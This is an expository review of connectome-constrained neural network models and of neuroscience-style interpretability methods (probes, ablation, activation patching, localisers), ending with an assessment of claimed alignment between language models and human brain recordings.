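Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of how recordings help predict neural activity when the wiring is known. They used a "teacher" network in place of a brain and gave a "student" network the teacher's exact connections, but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as gain (how steeply a neuron's output rises with its input) and bias (a constant added to the input). They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then tested whether the other neurons matched as well. Two of the teachers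 used real wiring, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the adult fly's heading system.

Student networks with the right connections can still have the wrong activity. But after training on recordings from a small number of neurons, they predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it combined, rather than on the size of the network. Students without the connectome failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

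This is partly because a network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million unknown connection strengths but only 2,000 unknown gains and biases. If the connections are free to vary, many different arrangements of the unrecorded neurons can produce the same activity in the recorded ones. Fixing the connections makes a wrong gain more likely to show up in the recordings, because changing one neuron's gain alters its effect on every neuron it connects to. And if the activity of all 1,000 neurons combines only five patterns, a handful of well-chosen neurons can reveal how all five change over time. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record next.

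This result is more hopeful than that of Qian and colleagues, whose models, fitted to 5% of a circuit's neurons, showed a line attractor when the circuit was actually a chain. Those models had to infer the connections from the recordings, whereas Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks started with them. The teacher was also the same kind of network as the students and differed only in its parameter values, an advantage that no model of a real brain has.

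A simulation by Lappalainen and colleagues suggests that the density of the wiring matters too. They built networks that classify handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task, keeping only the information about which units connect. The activity of matching units in the old and new networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, which should help, but it is still uncertain how well synapse counts indicate connection strength.

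### Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring

Researchers often try to show that a circuit's wiring matters by comparing a model with the real connections to one with scrambled connections. Liu points out that this comparison is often unfair, because modellers adjust the unmeasured properties until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values for the scrambled version.

Liu compared real and scrambled wiring in a model of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. The model learned whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. With the usual procedure, accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real output connections of the odour-responsive cells than with scrambled ones. The difference was the same when Liu tuned each version separately. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with evidence about how readily one subtype of these cells fires, accuracy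 was 0.09 lower with the real connections.

The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to that subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests about 44%. Near that share, the model with real wiring learned the task in only one of 120 settings. Since flies do learn about smells, Liu attributes the failure to an inadequate model rather than to the fly's wiring.

Other claims passed the same test. In Liu's model of the heading system, the real wiring kept a bump of activity going in 42% of 400 settings of the unmeasured properties, while fully rewired versions did so in none. Because the result doesn't rely on one convenient setting, it supports the idea that the heading system depends on its particular connections.

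Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in the motion model. A network with the fly's wiring seemed to learn faster than a random network, but the advantage disappeared when both started from the same random values. The study covered only the first 5 and 10 steps of training, so it is weak evidence of how the networks would compare after full training.

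The map can also contain errors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that the difference between two reconstructions of the same fly's heading circuit can be a sizeable fraction of the difference between two flies. Introducing either kind of difference made networks trained on one version fail. Real flies evidently cope with differences in wiring, so networks this fragile are probably missing something that makes the fly's compass robust.

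### Signals that bypass the wiring

The most direct test of a connectome is to activate each neuron in turn and see where the signal goes. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this in 113 worms whose neurons could be activated with light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the worm's head and recorded the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to meet a strict statistical standard.

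Because a response can travel through intermediate neurons, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network rather than just comparing each response with the number of synapses between the two cells. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression. Pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more strongly than others. But across all pairs, R² was below zero, meaning the predicted sizes were less accurate than always guessing the average response.

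The researchers next fitted the connection strengths and signs to the measured responses, allowing only connections that appear in the map. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong guesses about strengths and signs were only part of the problem.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons can release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this release, and the wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of cell would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that appear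 to communicate only this way, often as quickly as pairs that use synapses.

The simulation's assumptions about timing could explain some of the mismatch. The worms were also immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them less active than normal. But the timing assumptions can't explain why many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no detectable signal, or why the neuron RID affected cells it barely connects to. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signals in larger brains, where they have further to drift.

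The worm and fly studies tested different things, so the worm results need not contradict the fly model's success. Lappalainen and colleagues mostly tested what kind of image each cell type responds to most strongly, which signed wiring largely predicts. Randi and colleagues tested how strongly each individual neuron affects every other, which depends much more on what the wiring diagram omits.

### What each combination of data can support

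A reliable connectome can rule out a proposed mechanism that needs a direct synapse where there is none, but the two cells may still influence each other, since signals can take indirect routes or bypass synapses. Adding a task gives useful predictions about what cells respond to, but the 50 fly networks show that wiring and a task together can leave several mechanisms possible. Adding recordings from well-chosen neurons may be enough to predict the activity of the rest, if the model's equations suit the real cells.

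Researchers also need perturbations to test claims about causes, and connectomes can help them choose which to try. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a simulation of the fly's whole central brain, built from simple spiking neurons. The simulation predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to extend its mouthparts towards the sugar. Kyllmann and Keesey report that experiments silencing or activating neurons supported these predictions. They also describe a model of the fly's nerve cord, which predicted that a previously untested neuron, DNb08, would drive rhythmic leg movements. Activating DNb08 in living flies produced such movements, which confirms the neuron's effect but not the model's account of which downstream cells generate the rhythm.

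*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a more systematic approach, which is to estimate an "effectome" that specifies how strongly each neuron influences the others. Researchers would stimulate neurons and use the connectome to narrow down which influences are plausible. Because they control the stimulation, they should not mistake the effect of an unrecorded input shared by two neurons for the influence of one on the other. The paper's analysis suggests that much of the fly brain's activity involves small, largely independent groups of neurons, so researchers might be able to study one group at a time.

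Studies of mammals combine several kinds of incomplete data. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons from anatomical data, measurements of synapses and cells, and recordings of activity. They trained it only on responses to brief drifting stripes, but it also predicted responses to new contrasts and natural scenes. This is good evidence that the model captures more than the training data, though in the simulated zebrafish many wrong circuits also handled a new stimulus fairly well.

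Mammalian connectomes still cover only pieces of the brain, such as a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that a whole mouse connectome would take up roughly as much storage as a million laptops have. Nobody has a complete map of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, so researchers can't yet use one to test whether a network computes as a human brain does.

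## Neuroscience methods applied inside language models

Researchers who have a language model's weights can record and change every unit and connection in it, which nobody can do in a mammal's brain. If neuroscience's methods failed to explain the brain only because access is limited, they should be able to explain a language model. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks produce their outputs, now uses close variants of most of these methods.

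### The parts of a transformer

A transformer predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It represents each token of the text so far as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP takes the current lists as input and adds its output to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

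Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, gives the standard formula for an attention head. From the list at each position i, the head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Its output at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where j runs over the positions up to i, the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1, and d is the length of each key. The head therefore takes most from positions whose keys match its query. One well-studied type, the induction head, finds an earlier passage like the current one and copies whatever came next.

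Some obstacles in brain research don't arise in language models. The same text produces the same activity every time, so there is no noise ceiling to estimate, and the model doesn't tire, learn or heal between runs.

Researchers studying language models lack the background knowledge that neuroscientists have. A physiologist who lowers an electrode into visual area MT knows which area it has reached and can look up its cell types and connections. There is no such reference for the units in one layer of a transformer. Biologists can also compare species, as Pisokas and colleagues did with flies and locusts, to ask which features evolution has kept. For language models, the nearest substitute is to compare separately trained models. It isn't even clear that a single unit is a sensible part to study. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Naseem describes, networks represent more features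 than they have units by storing features as overlapping patterns of activity.

### Probes and what they can read

Probing, the counterpart of decoding in neuroscience, can test, for example, whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. But a probe may succeed mostly through its own learning. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) points out that a probe's results depend on the probe as well as on the activations it receives.

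Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. The researcher assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, so that "table" might count as an adverb wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as MLP probes but more selective, which is a good reason to prefer them.

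The control assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels. That assumption can fail, because the labels depend on the word and activations often identify it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that elicits the labels by prompting the model. The method was right about 94% of the time on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. By this control, it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

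Researchers may also need a control specific to their experiment. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when a researcher copies it into a run without the reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored both sets of probes on the same scale as choice probability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

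Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. The same is true of decoders applied to brain recordings.

### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. Much of the evidence about it comes from one simple task, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right.

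In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice. "S-inhibition" heads use this signal to steer attention away from John, and "name-mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy that name into the prediction.

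When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the model's performance fell less than those heads' role would suggest. Other heads partly replaced them, and heads that normally lower the correct name's score lowered it less. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary text. Later components usually made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected. Part of this compensation occurs because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before making its prediction. Removing one head's contribution can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining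 contributions.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this effect comes not from repair but from heads that act as counterweights in the intact model. Suppose the name movers add 5 to Mary's lead over John and a counterweight that responds to them subtracts 2, leaving a lead of 3. If the researcher removes the name movers, the counterweight's output also falls to 0, and so does the lead. The lead has dropped by 3, not 5, although no backup has switched on.

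Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys took up to a few hundred trials to compensate for a silenced LIP, but a language model compensates for a silenced component within a single run, without any change to its weights, so testing it early does not avoid the compensation.

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. The usual method sets the component's activity to zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero in normal use. Zeroing a unit can put later layers into a state that no text would produce, and performance may then fall even if the unit has nothing to do with the task. Replacing the activity with its average over many texts disrupts the model less, but the average can still be abnormal. The safest choice is to substitute activity recorded from the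 same component on another text.

### Swapping activity between two sentences

Researchers can also use activity from another text for activation patching, a more informative experiment and the closest counterpart of stimulation. To test one head on the name task, a researcher runs the model three times.

1. The model reads the sentence in which John gives the drink. The researcher records every activation and subtracts the logit for John from the logit for Mary. Suppose the result is 3.
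2. The model reads the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The correct answer is now John, and the result is −3.
3. The model reads the first sentence again, but the researcher replaces the head's output at the last word with its output from the second run. The rest of the computation continues as normal.

If the third result is 1, the swap has moved the model a third of the way from one answer to the other, since (3 − 1)/(3 − (−3)) = 1/3. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting altered activity into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting normal activity into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

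The result doesn't show what the head's activity represents. It might represent a name, or only whether the giver was mentioned first or second. An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities, but the researcher first has to write down an algorithm. Here, the algorithm could first compute a variable P, which records whether the giver is the first or second name, and then answer with the other name. In the sentence where John gives the drink, P is "second" and the answer is the first name, Mary.

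In another sentence, "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Alice gave a drink to", P is "first" and the answer is Tom. If the researcher moves this value of P into the Mary-and-John problem, the algorithm returns that problem's second name, John. So if a component carries P, copying its activity from the Alice sentence into the Mary-and-John sentence should make the model output "John". If the component carries the answer itself, the model should output "Tom", and if it plays no part, the model should still output "Mary".

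Researchers repeat this with many pairs of sentences and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* sets out the theory behind the test, in which an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. The test provides the causal evidence that Kaplan and Craver's second condition requires and that a brain score lacks.

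To explain a whole behaviour, researchers usually look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task when the rest of the model carries activity from an altered sentence. (It isn't the only option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines stepping between a few discrete states.) Hanna and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as

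F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the whole model's score, m_C is the circuit's score and m_∅ is the score when all the activity comes from the altered sentence. With the numbers above, a circuit that scores 2.1 has a faithfulness of (2.1 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues accepted.

Testing connections this way requires a separate run for each one, and even a model with 410 million parameters can have 80,000 connections between components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each component, it computes (z′ − z) · g, where z and z′ are the component's activity on the normal and altered sentences and g is how steeply the score changes with that activity. This is fast, but it assumes that the score changes linearly with activity, so researchers need to check the important effects by actually swapping the activity.

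### Looking for language units

Neuroscientists find the human language network with a functional localiser. They scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the parts of the brain that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with 18 language models. They used a t-test to compare each unit's responses to 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, all twelve items long. They called the units with the highest t-values the model's "language units".

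The researchers then ablated these units in ten models. After losing the top 1%, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "fool" over and over, but after losing a random 1%, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. Ablating the most selective 0.125% of units substantially lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while ablating the same number of random units made little difference.

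Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localiser picked out outlier units. A few units in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and merely rounding their values can severely impair a model. Zeroing them would therefore do serious damage whether or not they have a special role in language. This objection is only partly convincing, because a t-test divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty, so multiplying a unit's activity by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But the localiser could still select outliers that respond reliably to sentences, and three random samples of units would contain few of them. A fairer test would compare the language units with other units whose activations are typically as large.

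The number of units removed also matters. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a localiser for grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). Ablating the top 0.5% of units lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Ablating the top 5% lowered scores by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units the researchers chose.

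Localisers have done worse for other abilities. Neuroscientists find the brain regions that people use to think about others' beliefs by contrasting ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For regions involved in demanding thought, they can contrast hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues found matching units in only some models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Ablating the selected units hurt performance no more than ablating random ones. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units hurt performance the most. Ablating the arithmetic units also hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than ablating the belief units did.

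Selecting units by their effect on the answer seems to work much better than selecting them by their response. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects, then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from altered prompts. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind, compared with 2.5 on tasks of a different kind. Disrupting the language neurons lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by less than half a point.

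Tasks of one kind also share vocabulary, so the neurons might only reflect what a text is about. A result from GPT-2 counts against this explanation. GPT-2 can't do the reasoning tasks, and it separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The study is good evidence that large models use different neurons for different kinds of problem, but it doesn't show what those neurons compute. Two systems can divide up their work in the same way and still compute differently.

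Other measures give less clear results. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Pairs of grammar and vocabulary tasks shared a median of 15% of their combined connections, hardly more than the 11% they shared with tasks such as recalling a capital city. But the two groups did separate when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for separate English and Chinese neurons in 17 models. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The pattern also changed with how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

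### How many explanations fit one network

These disagreements might only mean that researchers need better measurements. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One had two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in many ways. It might compute "A or B" and "A and B" and then check that only the first is true, or it might compute "A but not B" and "B but not A" and check whether either is true.

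Méloux and colleagues first listed every sub-network and found 85 that still computed XOR when they deleted everything else. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a sub-network as a logical step, such that the steps matched the units' activity and led to the right answer. They found an average of 536 interpretations per sub-network. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions would succeed every time. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

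Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

The researchers know every weight in the network, so the ambiguity is only about which simpler description to give. Part of it arises because XOR has only four inputs, apart from the added noise, which gives an explanation few chances to fail. Many of the explanations also locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Still, two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly in one network, so passing can't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits. Nobody can list every candidate in a large model, but just the last few layers of a network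 that recognised handwritten digits contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to finding more than one explanation for the same network. One is that an explanation only needs to predict and control the network, so having several does no harm. That is reasonable for an engineer but not for someone who wants to know whether a network and a brain take the same steps. A second is to prefer the simplest circuit, but this didn't single one out in their experiments. A third is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

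### Mappings that do the work themselves

The XOR experiments matched variables to particular units. In a language model, a variable such as P may be spread over many units, so researchers usually learn a mapping that gathers it into one place, make the swap there and map the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can take any form, the test is uninformative, because any algorithm that solves a task then counts as a description of any network that solves it.

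The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and has some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output. Finally, the network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can carry out the algorithm in place of the network, by identifying the input from the activity, computing what the algorithm would do and setting the activity to a pattern that produces the required answer.

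Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice, using the name task and an algorithm much like the one with the variable P. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models, a family of small open language models, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model got better at the task during training.

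This supports allowing only linear mappings, as most researchers already do. However, a network may encode some variables non-linearly, and a linear mapping will miss those. Thobani and colleagues could decide how flexible a mapping to allow by seeing how flexible it had to be to map one animal onto another. Researchers have no comparable test when one side of the mapping is an algorithm that someone wrote down.

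Another safeguard is to score the mapping on interventions that weren't used to fit it. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues used separate test sentences and the random models still passed, so new sentences of the same kind are not enough. A stricter test would also change the sentence structure. Researchers should also fit the same mapping to an untrained copy of the model, as a control task for interventions. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy just as well, its fit to the trained model isn't evidence about what the model has learned.

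### Different circuits, same mechanism

If one network can contain thousands of valid circuits, finding different circuits on two occasions may not mean much. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. A model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

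Rare and common words seemed to use different circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined connections. Circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but those found with more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. These results alone might suggest that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

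But two searches with words from the same band shared only 38% of their connections. Connections that appeared in just one band rarely turned up in a repeat search, and adding them to a circuit improved its performance on the other bands nearly as much as on their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activity between bands and found it interchangeable. Each search had apparently picked a different set of connections from one redundant mechanism.

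Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. For word frequency, the tests could still have missed very small effects. They also compared connections between whole components, so they would not have detected different features inside one head.

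The way researchers score circuits can hide such problems. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' result answers part of Méloux and colleagues' challenge. Circuits that overlap little can be versions of one mechanism, so counting circuits overstates the number of rival explanations. The result doesn't help when two explanations use different intermediate variables. In that case, the best protection is to state the claim at a fixed level of description. A failed swap could refute the claim "This model tracks whether the giver came first or second, in these layers, up to a linear map, for sentences of this form." The claim "This is the circuit for completing names" is much harder to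 test, because it leaves open which differences would count against it. Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two also depends on which differences count.

### Using networks to test neuroscience's tools

In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Grace Lindsay and David Bau argue that neuroscientists should test their analysis methods on artificial networks. A language model is arguably a better stand-in for a brain than the chip Jonas and Kording studied, because it learned its task and no engineer designed its circuits.

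The failure of the false-belief localiser in language models shows that such tests can be hard to interpret. In people, the localiser reliably identifies a network of brain regions using the same twenty stories, but fMRI selects patches of tissue that each contain many neurons, not single units. The method may be poor at finding the units that matter, or the models may have no specialised units to find. To tell which, researchers could try the localiser on a network built with separate parts for reasoning about beliefs and for arithmetic.

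## Comparing language models with the human language system

Nobody has yet shown that a language model processes language as people do. Activity inside these models predicts activity in the human brain, but part of the early evidence came from flawed tests. Some of the rest may reflect simple properties of a text, such as a word's position in a passage. Researchers have removed brain-like activity from models to see what the models lose. Direct experiments on the brain's language areas are harder to do, because surgeons reach those areas only when a patient needs treatment.

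### The claim about next-word prediction

The best-known comparison is *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which applied the brain score from vision research to 43 language models. The models ranged in complexity from fixed word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, to transformers such as GPT-2 XL.

The recordings came from three earlier experiments. In one, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In another, five people read 52 unconnected sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The researchers analysed only each person's language areas, which they found with a functional localiser.

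GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best. Its score was close to the noise ceiling for the passages and the unconnected sentences, and 32% of the ceiling for the stories. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores (r = 0.44, averaged over the experiments), while skill at other language tasks did not correlate with them. Even untrained models with random weights scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predicting upcoming words fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer's architecture contributes to the match.

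For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so even a model that reached it explained only about a tenth of the variance in the recorded responses. Two models could process a sentence quite differently without the difference showing in data this noisy.

### What simpler signals explain

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). One of them, Idan Blank, was also an author of the original paper. Their main objection is that Schrimpf and colleagues split the data by randomly assigning sentences to either fitting or testing the mapping. A mapping fitted partly on the second and fourth sentences of a passage might therefore be tested on the third. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the words, so a mapping can predict the response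 to the third sentence fairly well by interpolating between the responses to its neighbours.

To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that encodes only which sentences were close together in time. For a passage of three sentences, its activity might be (1, 0.6, 0.1), (0.6, 1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 1), and each of the other passages has its own units. With the random division, this model predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better.

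The remedy is to hold out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing. The timing model then scores zero by design. GPT-2 XL's score fell but remained above zero. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* had reported a similar drop for the passages, from about 0.35 to about 0.10, but could not separate the effect of timing from the difficulty of predicting responses to unfamiliar topics. Hadidi and colleagues reduced that difficulty by fitting the mapping on some passages from each topic and testing it on others.

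Changing the division also changed the conclusions. For the passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best under the random division, but the middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. More importantly, the link between brain scores and next-word prediction was no longer significant among models that take context into account. It appeared only when the comparison included fixed word vectors, which do badly at both.

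Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining score simple features could explain. They used a word's or sentence's position in the text and the number of words that people read or heard at each step, and for the passages they added fixed word vectors. If R² is the share of variance in the recordings that a set of features explains, the overlap is

1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) / R² of GPT-2 XL.

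Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance, the simple features explain 9%, and the two together explain 11%. GPT-2 XL adds two percentage points to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for the other eight of its ten points, or 80%. The third column of the table shows results from the random division, and the fourth shows results from the stricter one.

| Recordings | GPT-2 XL's original score, as a share of the ceiling | Share of its predictions explained by closeness in time | Share explained by simple features |
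|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | About 100% | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Unconnected sentences, ECoG | About 100% | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | 32% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions at only about 3.4% of locations in the passage data and 4.7% of electrodes, and nowhere in the story data. For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word count explained more than 98% of what the model predicted. This removes the main reason for thinking that a transformer's architecture is brain-like before training.

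The results for trained models are harder to interpret. In the ECoG experiment, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Word position will predict that rise, but so will a good theory of how people combine words. GPT-2 XL was also at a disadvantage in the stricter test, because its layers have 1,600 units and the recordings cover only a few hundred sentences, which makes it hard to fit the right weights. The reanalysis therefore shows that these recordings can't support the 2021 claims, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL has nothing in common with the brain.

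### Larger studies and the order of processing

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed with the main criticism in his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), but worried that it would lead readers to reject a whole field. He checked many other studies and found that most did not divide their data at random. One of them, by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings from about 100 people. Nastase also pointed out that the method for choosing language areas favours areas that respond strongly to every sentence, whereas a brain score depends on how much responses differ between sentences. The areas left out might have been easier for a language model to predict.

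In their preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi and colleagues attributed most of the interesting connections in the three datasets to fragile methods and confounds. In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that these problems produced some of the apparent alignment, and they report that only one of 28 studies of other recordings had used a random division.

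Even if larger studies are right that better prediction goes with a closer match to the brain, prediction could be an indirect cause. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) points out that a model's middle layers match the brain best, while the layers that produce the prediction come at the end. As models get better at prediction, the most predictive layers and the most brain-like ones move further apart. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training and found that the match with the brain tracked the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for other purposes. Both results fit the idea that learning to predict words makes a model extract features of language that the brain also extracts, whether or not the brain learns them by predicting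 words.

Some of the best new evidence for a deeper similarity concerns timing. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025), three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. The researchers gave 22 language models the same text. For nine layers of each model, they fitted a linear map from the brain recordings to the layer's activity and found how long after the start of a word the map worked best. They then correlated these times with layer depth.

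Deeper layers matched later brain responses. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99. Untrained models did not show this pattern, so having layers isn't enough to produce it. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion. The pattern also held for two models with recurrent designs. It was about as strong for surprising words as for expected ones, which suggests that it doesn't depend on whether the model predicted the word correctly.

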